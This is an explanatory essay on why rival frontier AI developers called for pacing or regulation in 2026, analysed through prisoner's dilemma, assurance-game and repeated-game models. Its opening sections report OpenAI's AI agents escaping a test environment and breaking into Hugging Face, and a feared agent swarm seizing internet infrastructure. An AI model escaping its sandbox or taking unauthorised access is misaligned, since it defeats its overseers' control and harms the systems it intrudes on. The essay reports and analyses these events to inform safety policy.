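# Why Rival Frontier AI Developers Might All Call for Caution or Regulation: Game-Theoretic Explanations

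## What the rival developers said, and why it needs explaining

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four competing artificial intelligence companies said within nine hours that the industry should develop AI more slowly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay saying so at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details still needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called the four companies the biggest AI laboratories and said they rarely agree on anything.

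All four are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and each stands to gain a great deal by getting ahead. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help explain why such rivals would all ask for caution, or for rules that bind themselves.

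Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly, he wrote, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He asked for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

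### From June to November

Anthropic had raised the matter three months earlier, in a post that Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* dates to 4 June. The post, *When AI builds itself*, reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and offered this as evidence that AI was speeding up AI development. It also proposed that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quoted the requirements Anthropic attached, which were that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

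OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic at first. It wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should set the rules. This was not a reply to Anthropic, although it reads like one in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, which set the two positions side by side. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) came out on 3 June, the day before Anthropic's post. The two companies' positions soon moved closer. By 8 June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when necessary (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*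 (2026) reported that Altman proposed a forum led by the United States to set safety standards at the start of July.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down at that time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which makes the statement look slightly less like a protest by employees against their employers.

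Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected several warnings from early September. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on at maximum speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, answered for the government that America could not pause because China would not. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei's essay appeared three days later.

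The companies all returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei published a second essay, with an outline for legislation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis endorsed an appeal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, noted that there had been a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws in the eleven weeks since the September essay.

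### What they asked for

These appeals differed, though news reports grouped them together as calls to "hit the brakes". None of the four company heads asked for development to stop now. In June, Anthropic wanted the *option* of a pause, and by November Amodei (2026) was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, has pushed to force a halt, and VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models altogether.

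Even on pacing, Anthropic and OpenAI mean different things. Amodei wants to limit the rate at which capabilities grow, while Altman and Brockman want to limit the level they reach relative to people, with a series of thresholds that a developer may cross only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring the level by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not specify where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A developer could therefore accept their proposal in full without knowing whether it would ever have to slow down. The proposal appeared in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which also called it "imperative to continue building smarter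 AI".

Another kind of request is for audits, which make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised but do not themselves slow anyone down. Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's work. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other developers.

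Legislation would compel developers to comply. Lehane's version would cover the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems and exempt startups and small developers. Amodei's November outline goes further in at least one respect, because he suggested giving government the power to block training or releases. An international agreement would extend the rules to developers whom American law does not reach, but the requests for one are the vaguest. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, which nearly anyone could accept.

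So the companies agree on less than the headlines of 12 September suggested. They all prefer slower progress under common rules but have not agreed on what the rules should be. Even this much agreement is surprising because most businesses, as VandeHei and Allen remark, have fought limits on competition. A call to slow down is more surprising still from a company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Anthropic asked everyone to slow down, it was ahead, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf took this as a reason for suspicion. A leader does have the most to protect by freezing the current ranking, but it also has the most to lose if a slowdown lets its rivals catch up.

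### How far this is a duopoly

A duopoly is a market led by two firms, each of which must consider how the other will respond. On 27 October, the label fitted Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that their models held the top five places on its capability index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, while Google's best model on the list, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50.

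Three weeks later the gap had nearly closed. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 60, more than the leading score in October. Other testers also put Anthropic and OpenAI in front but disagree on their order. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both models top the index of the research group Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work.

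Rankings based on users' votes do not show this duopoly. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November. Meta was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings, cautions that the votes reflect taste and do not test ability. None of these tables measures sales, which define a duopoly in the economist's strict sense.

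Chinese developers also matter because many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In October the best such models already released scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, scored 46.

Reasoning about two firms is therefore an approximation. It works well enough for studying what Anthropic and OpenAI infer from each other's statements, but poorly for judging whether a slowdown would last, because a third developer a few points behind could overtake two that had slowed. A delay of a few weeks concerns the two or three leaders, while a delay of two years concerns every company that could catch up in that time. Amodei made the same point about countries when he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China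 before Chinese projects pull ahead.

### How to read a game

Game theorists describe a situation by listing the players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player. It counts everything the player cares about, which can include making money, avoiding disaster, and being admired.

Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, are at the same crossroads, where 200 drivers a day need fuel. A station makes $10 profit per driver at a high price and $6 at a low one. If both charge the same price, they split the drivers evenly. If one undercuts the other, 180 drivers go to the cheaper station and 20 to the other. Each cell of the table gives A's daily profit in dollars, then B's.

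| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 1,000, 1,000 | 200, 1,080 |
| **A charges low** | 1,080, 200 | 600, 600 |

Each column of the table fixes B's choice, so comparing A's numbers down a column shows which price is better for A. If B charges high, A earns 1,080 by charging low and 1,000 by charging high. If B charges low, A earns 600 by charging low and 200 by charging high. The low price is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant choice. B faces the same numbers, so the low price is its dominant choice too.

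So both stations charge the low price and earn 600. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Here both would prefer the top left cell, but neither can get there alone.

Small changes in the numbers can change the game. Suppose each station has only enough pumps to serve 150 drivers a day. Undercutting now brings in 150 drivers at $6, or $900, which is less than the $1,000 from leaving prices high. The undercut station keeps 50 drivers and earns $500, still less than the $600 it would get by matching the low price. Neither station has a dominant choice any more, because each does best by copying the other. There are two Nash equilibria, one with both prices high and one with both low, and which one results depends on what each owner expects the other to do.

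If the government sets a legal minimum at the high price, then under the original numbers each station earns $1,000 instead of $600, and drivers pay an extra $800 a day in total. Both owners have good reason to lobby for this law even though it restricts them, while neither has any reason to raise its price alone if the other stays low. It is therefore ordinary for self-interested rivals to request binding rules, but the request does not prove greed. If the cheap fuel were dangerous and the owners lived next door, they might ask for the same law out of fear, and an outsider who heard only the request could not tell which payoffs lay behind it.

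The same difficulty arises with the AI developers, and there are three main explanations of what they said. The first is that each wants to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. Axios likened this situation in July to the prisoner's dilemma, the game the petrol stations play in the table. The second is that each would profit from the rules, for instance because they would weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. The third is that each is speaking to influence customers, staff, voters or lawmakers. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, combined the second and third on the night of 12 September, when he wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI did not slow down voluntarily, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". More than one explanation can be true at once. An executive can be frightened of the technology, expect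 to do well out of regulation and know that the company's engineers are listening, and the mixture of motives may well differ between Anthropic and OpenAI.

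## First explanation: each wants to slow down but cannot do so alone

The simplest explanation is that the calls are sincere. Suppose the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI believe what they say about the danger, and each would gladly slow their company down if the other did too. Each also expects that if their company slowed down alone, the other company would take its customers and researchers and build the dangerous systems anyway. A company in that position would keep building as fast as it could while publicly asking for a rule that slowed everyone.

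People in the industry describe their position in much this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that employees signed in July, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that the leading developers could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but are held back by competition, a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China, and the race to sell shares to the public. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, added that AI stocks fell in the week of the September appeals, so even a sincere executive could expect investors to punish a slowdown.

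There is a little evidence that the companies will accept some losses even if their rivals do not. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both are the companies' own accounts, and any company might stop training for a while after losing control of its agents. This evidence is consistent with the companies being sincere, but it does not prove that they are.

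### Racing while asking for rules

Game theorists usually label the four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by letter. T is the "temptation" payoff, for racing while the other player holds back. R is the "reward" when both hold back, P is the "punishment" when both race, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For the petrol stations, these payoffs were $1,080, $1,000, $600 and $200.

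Because P is above S, a developer whose rival is racing does better to race as well. Because R is above P, it would prefer a rule that binds both developers to the current race. Because T is above R, it would do better still if the rule bound only its rival. A developer can therefore race while its rival is free to do so and still lobby for a rule that restrains them both.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, borrows two terms for this problem from the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn. A player's "inclinations" are its preferences about its own behaviour, and its "regulatory interests" are its preferences about the behaviour of others. In a collective action problem the two conflict. The paper also gives an example from outside frontier AI. In 2018 Microsoft called for a law requiring companies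 to guard against the misuse of facial recognition, since the cost of building safeguards might exceed the benefit to any company not legally responsible for the harm.

So a company can race and ask for rules at the same time without being hypocritical. Doing both does not prove that it is sincere, just as a petrol station's request for a minimum price would not reveal its owner's motive. Even a sincere company might not be a reliable partner, because T is greater than R, which gives it a reason to cheat once the rule exists.

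### How the danger changes the game

The argument so far assumes that the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but a simple model shows that they may not be. Two equally capable developers each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one races, it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. With probability p, the winner's system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend. If the system is aligned, the winner gets W and the loser gets L. If it is misaligned, there is a disaster and both get D, a negative number.

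Each payoff is the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its chance. In the last two columns, W is 10, L is −10 and D is −90.

| What happens | Payoff to the developer | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − p)W + pD | 5 | −10 |
| Both race (P) | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses alone (S) | (1 − p)L + pD | −14 | −26 |

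At 5% the payoffs rank T, R, P, S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% they rank R, T, P, S, which makes it an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Racing alone now yields −10 and pausing together yields 0, so a developer that is sure its rival has paused will pause too. If the rival races, racing is still better, at −18 against −26 for pausing. Each developer does best by copying the other, as in the example of the petrol stations with too few pumps, so there are again two Nash equilibria, both pausing and both racing.

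The game changes at the point where racing alone is worth exactly as much as pausing together:

(1 − p)W + pD = 0, which gives p = W / (W − D).

With these numbers the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. The developer prefers to join a rival's pause if p is above 10%, but races even if its rival pauses when p is lower. The threshold falls as disaster gets worse relative to victory. It is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad.

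The threshold does not depend on L, so the fear of losing the race, however strong, gives a developer no reason to race against a rival that it knows has paused. But the stronger that fear, the worse it is to be wrong about what the rival is doing.

Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which would place them at or beyond the threshold in this example. But nobody knows what numbers they would choose for W and D, and their forecasts are about AI in general, while p is the chance that the next winner's system is misaligned. The figures therefore make an assurance game plausible but don't establish it.

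### Enforcement or assurance

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worth little even between developers who understand each other perfectly, because each gains by breaking it. The payoffs have to change. At p = 5%, suppose the law imposes a penalty of 6 on any developer that races. Racing alone then yields −1, so a developer will pause if its rival does. If the rival races, racing yields −10.5, which is still better than the −14 from pausing alone, so the penalty only turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty of 10 would reduce the two racing payoffs to −5 and −14.5, and pausing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

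In the assurance game no penalty is necessary in principle. What each developer needs is confidence about the other, and the amount it needs depends on the danger. Let q be the chance it gives to the rival's pausing. As Askell and her colleagues set out for the general case, it should cooperate when

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

At p = 20%, this holds once q exceeds about 44%. At p = 11%, just over the threshold, q must exceed about 90%. Two developers could therefore both prefer a joint pause, each know that the other does too, and still race because neither is 90% sure that the other will pause.

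Martin, like Axios, called the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma. But Martin wrote that neither company wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other would not take advantage, which is closer to the assurance game. In a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance that the rival will slow down makes racing more attractive, because the developer that races can then expect T, the temptation payoff.

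The companies' requests suggest that they have both games in mind. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for "verifiability", which players in an assurance game lack. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. But Amodei's November outline for legislation includes speed limits on AI development, and legal limits are a remedy for the other game, in which players would otherwise cheat.

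A developer has good reason to ask for enforcement even if it would keep its own word. Suppose one developer puts p at 20% and the other at 5%, with the same W, L and D. The more optimistic developer will race whatever the other does. Knowing this, the more worried one races too, because racing gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26. A single confident rival is therefore enough to rule out the better equilibrium. Inspection cannot restore it, because it would only confirm that the rival is racing. The worried developer needs either a law or a rival that changes its mind.

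The assurance game, or stag hunt, is still the easier problem. Askell and her colleagues note that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes that solve a stag hunt would not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

### When a sincere call would make no sense

In both games the developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but different numbers can reverse that preference. If coming second is not so bad, because the loser can sell copies of the winner's technology or catch up later, L might be −2 instead of −10. If p is also only 2%, racing alone is worth 8, a joint race about 2.1, and a joint pause 0. Both developers would then rather race each other than pause together, which game theorists call deadlock. A developer in this position has nothing to gain from a rule that slows both, so if it calls for one, it must want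 something else, such as the goodwill of voters or a rule that it expects to burden someone else.

A strong leader can be in this position while its rival is not. With the original payoffs, if one developer has an 80% chance of winning a joint race and p = 5%, the race is worth 1.2 to the leader and −10.2 to the rival. The rival wants a pause, but the leader prefers to keep racing unless p exceeds 6.25%. Other things being equal, a leader has to see a higher risk than a follower does before it will sincerely ask everyone to stop.

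Amodei, however, called for coordinated pacing rather than a halt. He wrote in his September essay that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, the leader would win later but keep most of its chance of winning, so even a modest fear of disaster would be enough to make its call for pacing sincere. A company with no such fear would also give up little by making the same call.

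Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found a similar three-way division by another method in *To regulate or not*. Their competitors, which could be businesses, nations or regions, imitate whichever strategy has been most successful. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is large and near, competitors do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads through imitation only if that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, all the competitors do better by taking the risk, and regulation leaves them worse off. Regulation helps between 33% and 78%, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Above 78%, the competitors become careful without regulation.

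These percentages depend on the invented speed of 1.5 and on the assumption that competitors copy success instead of reasoning ahead, so they do not measure the true level of danger from AI. The order of the zones is more useful than the percentages. A sincere request for a binding rule makes most sense in the middle zone, where the danger is large enough to make joint restraint worthwhile but too small to make each developer restrain itself without a rule.

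### Models in which slowing down does not end the race

Modelling pacing as a joint pause from which no one gains anything is crude. It also treats p as fixed, and Amodei has objected to imagining AI development as a throw of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He describes the purpose of pacing as lowering that probability. Two models of rivalry between states allow for this effect.

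*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the second receives B, which is smaller but still positive. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

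Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but also incurs the cost c. Despite the paper's title, Abraham and colleagues found that the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain is larger than c. If c is larger, it is a coordination game in which both countries can settle at the baseline pace. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so any cost above 1.6 makes restraint stable.

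If the other country is already accelerating, the cost c is incurred either way, and the baseline country gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. This formalizes the argument developers make when they point to their rivals. It is rather too strong, because in the real world two careless projects may well be more dangerous than one.

The RAND model rules out deadlock because two countries that both accelerate have the same even chances as two that are both patient, but also incur c. Both therefore always prefer joint restraint. This assumption is reasonable for exact equals, but it means the model cannot test whether a front-runner truly wants to slow down.

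*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that can each either race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain) or join a moratorium. In the model, a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both, while a state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. If both join the moratorium, one of them still eventually wins, more safely, and the leader remains the more likely winner.

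Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both would pause if each could rely on the other to do the same, as in an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Their formulas can be used to calculate where the borders lie. If two states are equal, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence (their uncertainty setting of 0.1), the outcome depends on the ratio of how bad catastrophe is to how good a safe win is. Both race if the ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in Trust, and above that each would pause even if the other raced. If the leader instead has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, it will pause, even against a racing laggard, once the ratio reaches about 1.4.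 The laggard will keep racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6.

This reverses the earlier result, in which a strong leader was the last to want a pause. The results differ because the earlier pause cancelled the prize, while this one leaves the leader likely to win it. Whether a front-runner's call for restraint is surprising therefore depends on how the restraint would affect its lead, which remains unclear when a developer asks for "pacing" without settling the details.

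*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI development teams, which could belong to companies or governments. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The result depends on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, the number of teams, and their "enmity", which is how much each team minds another's success. If skill and risk-taking matter about equally, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, then the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero, because neither team gains enough from winning to accept any risk.

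A less expected finding is that information can make matters worse. If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities exactly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that it would otherwise lack. This complicates the case for verification, since inspectors who confirm that a developer is keeping its promise may also reveal how far it has progressed. In an assurance game, developers need evidence that their rivals are keeping their promises, but they don't need to know how capable those rivals are. Public rankings already reveal a good deal about capability.

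Of these papers, only the one by Askell and colleagues is directly about firms. It lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which are trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit from joint restraint, a small loss from being the only one to hold back, a small gain from exploiting someone else's restraint, and a heavy loss if everybody races. Close competition undermines several of these conditions because a developer that slows down can quickly lose first place. Anthropic and OpenAI are so evenly matched that plausibly neither dares to slow down alone, though each also has a great deal to gain by exploiting the other's restraint.

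Results about states need adjusting before they apply to companies. In the RAND model, countries guide what their firms do, and the firms have no strategy of their own. No higher authority can punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement, but the US government could fine both Anthropic and OpenAI. Asking that government for a binding rule is the obvious way for two companies to escape a prisoner's dilemma, and it would be odder if they sincerely wanted to slow down and did not ask. Such a rule would not bind developers beyond that government's reach.

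### Who bears the cost of a disaster

The weakest point in the argument for sincerity is D, because the threshold depends on what the developer itself stands to lose, and most of the victims of an AI disaster would be other people. A company cannot lose more than it has, and Askell and her colleagues warn that this limit may lead it to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

Suppose a developer counts only its own ruin and so sets D at −10 instead of −90, with W still at 10 and L at −10. The threshold rises from 10% to 50%. At p = 20%, racing alone is now worth 6 and a joint race is worth −2, so the assurance game has turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. If L is only −2, a joint race is worth 1.2 and the developer is in deadlock. It would rather have everyone race than have everyone stop, at a level of danger that the public might find intolerable.

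Han and colleagues report that their zones do not shift when the racers share the damage among themselves. But the objection concerns damage to people outside the race, so this result does not answer it.

A better answer is that some disasters would harm everyone, including the company. An executive who expects AI to kill everyone expects to die too, along with the company's shareholders. Askell and her colleagues accept that a company will take some account of a harm that also falls on itself or its customers, though they add that it may still give the harm too little weight. They also call the purely profit-seeking company an abstraction, useful as a worst case, since the people who run and staff companies care how their products affect others. D can include that concern, and for a founder who has worried about AI for years it probably does, but it is harder to say how much of it would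 remain under pressure from investors.

The force of the objection therefore depends on the size of the disaster. A company could pay for the smaller accidents, and the courts could make it do so. Even the attack on the internet that Amodei fears, which would do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, might be within the means of a company worth a trillion, if the law made it pay for all of it. The largest disasters would kill or ruin everyone, including the company's executives. Between these extremes are catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer many times over but leave its leaders alive and well. In those cases, a developer's self-interest is the poorest guide to what it ought to do, and its call for restraint depends most on whether its leaders care about other people.

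Even there, a company that bears too little of the harm may still sincerely want a common rule. With D at −10 and L at −10, it prefers a joint pause at 0 to a joint race at −2, but it lacks a sufficient reason to obey the rule when nobody is checking. Making developers legally responsible for harm to outsiders would supply part of that reason. If the law moved D from −10 to −90, the threshold would fall from 50% back to 10%. At a 20% risk, two companies that had needed outside enforcement would then need only to trust each other.

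## When two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a law

The petrol stations at the crossroads chose their prices only once, but real stations can change their prices every morning and read each other's signs. Suppose each owner charges the high price as long as the other does, but switches to the low price for good if the other undercuts. Undercutting now earns an extra $80 on the first day and loses $400 every day after that. An owner who cares at all about next week will keep charging the high price, so both prices can stay high without a legal minimum.

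AI developers also compete with each other day after day. If the same reasoning applied to them, a developer that wanted a joint slowdown might not need the law it was asking for. It could slow down, watch its rival, and speed up again if the rival did not follow.

### How soon the rival retaliates

Game theorists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. A developer that keeps to a joint slowdown gets R, the reward payoff, in every period. One that cheats gets T, the temptation payoff, until its rival notices k periods later, and then P, the punishment payoff, for ever. Averaged over all periods, with later ones counting for less, cheating is worth (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

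δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The discount factor must be at least 0.50 if the rival notices after one period, 0.71 if it notices after two, and 0.94 if it notices after twelve. For the petrol stations, whose owners notice within a day, 0.17 is enough.

Ordinary impatience is unlikely to prevent cooperation. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would still prefer to be honest even if its rival took six years to discover cheating. But the discount factor also has to include the chance that the race will still be going on when the rival finds out. If each month brings a one-in-five chance that somebody wins the race for good, the rival must notice cheating within three months to deter it, even if both companies are perfectly patient. If both know exactly when the race will end, neither will cooperate at all. Nobody can punish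 cheating in the last period, so both will cheat then. Since they will cheat then anyway, the threat of punishment can't deter cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start.

A large prize at the finish can also make retaliation ineffective. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) gave the competitors in their race model a new strategy of developing safely in the first round and then copying whatever the other did. Strategies of this kind help cooperation to spread in most repeated games, but here the strategy made no difference. An unsafe developer gains a small lead in the first round, and a rival that then copies its speed never closes the gap, so the unsafe developer still takes the prize. Retaliation works between the petrol stations because they compete for customers again each day,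 whereas a lead in AI may last.

When the condition holds, cooperation can last, but it isn't guaranteed. If each developer expects the other to race forever, both will race, no matter how patient they are.

### A race against safety research

As AI development proceeds, capabilities accumulate, and so does the danger if safety work falls behind. The standard repeated game leaves this out because every period is the same. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) included both kinds of accumulation in a model dated twelve days after the September appeals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they asked when firms that only want to maximise profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

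The model has two firms. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

The danger depends only on the leading firm's capability. There is no risk while that capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate λ that may rise the further capability exceeds the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

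Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress therefore raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

The firms in the model care about a disaster only because they would lose their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. The model is a useful test of the first explanation because any restraint in it comes from self-interest.

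Two patterns of behaviour matter most. In the *racing profile*, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the *pacing profile*, each firm's speed depends on its position relative to its rival and the safety threshold. If the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed g. If they are level but already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, or race if safety is too far behind. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is best for itself, which can mean waiting immediately, racing a little further first, or never waiting.

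### Three levels of danger

Suppose both firms have just reached the threshold, and the risk above it is constant. If both race, the total value of each firm's future profits, per dollar of its current annual profit, is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

If both pace, profits grow more slowly but there is no risk, and the value is

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If r is 0.2 a year, α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and g is 0.5, pacing together is worth 6.67. The table compares this with racing together at three levels of risk. The last two columns apply the same profit formula to a firm that behaves differently from its rival, assuming neither ever reacts to the other.

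| Disaster rate λ | Both pace | Both race | It races, rival paces | It paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 14.29 | 4.55 |
| 0.08 | 6.67 | 5.56 | 7.69 | 3.57 |
| 0.12 | 6.67 | 4.55 | 5.88 | 3.13 |

If the firms could choose their speed only once, the three rows would be the deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game from the previous section. But they can watch each other and change speed, so firms in the middle row have a better chance of slowing down together than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

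At a rate of 0.02, both firms prefer the joint race, and permanent joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium because either firm could guarantee itself at least 8.33 by racing, whatever its rival did. Both results hold up to a rate of (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), so the slowdown is worthwhile only if it removes a risk larger than that.

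The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α or 0.10, is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down and its rival does not. Above this rate, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing, because the leader alone determines the danger until the rival catches up. The pacing profile is then an equilibrium, and all-out racing no longer is.

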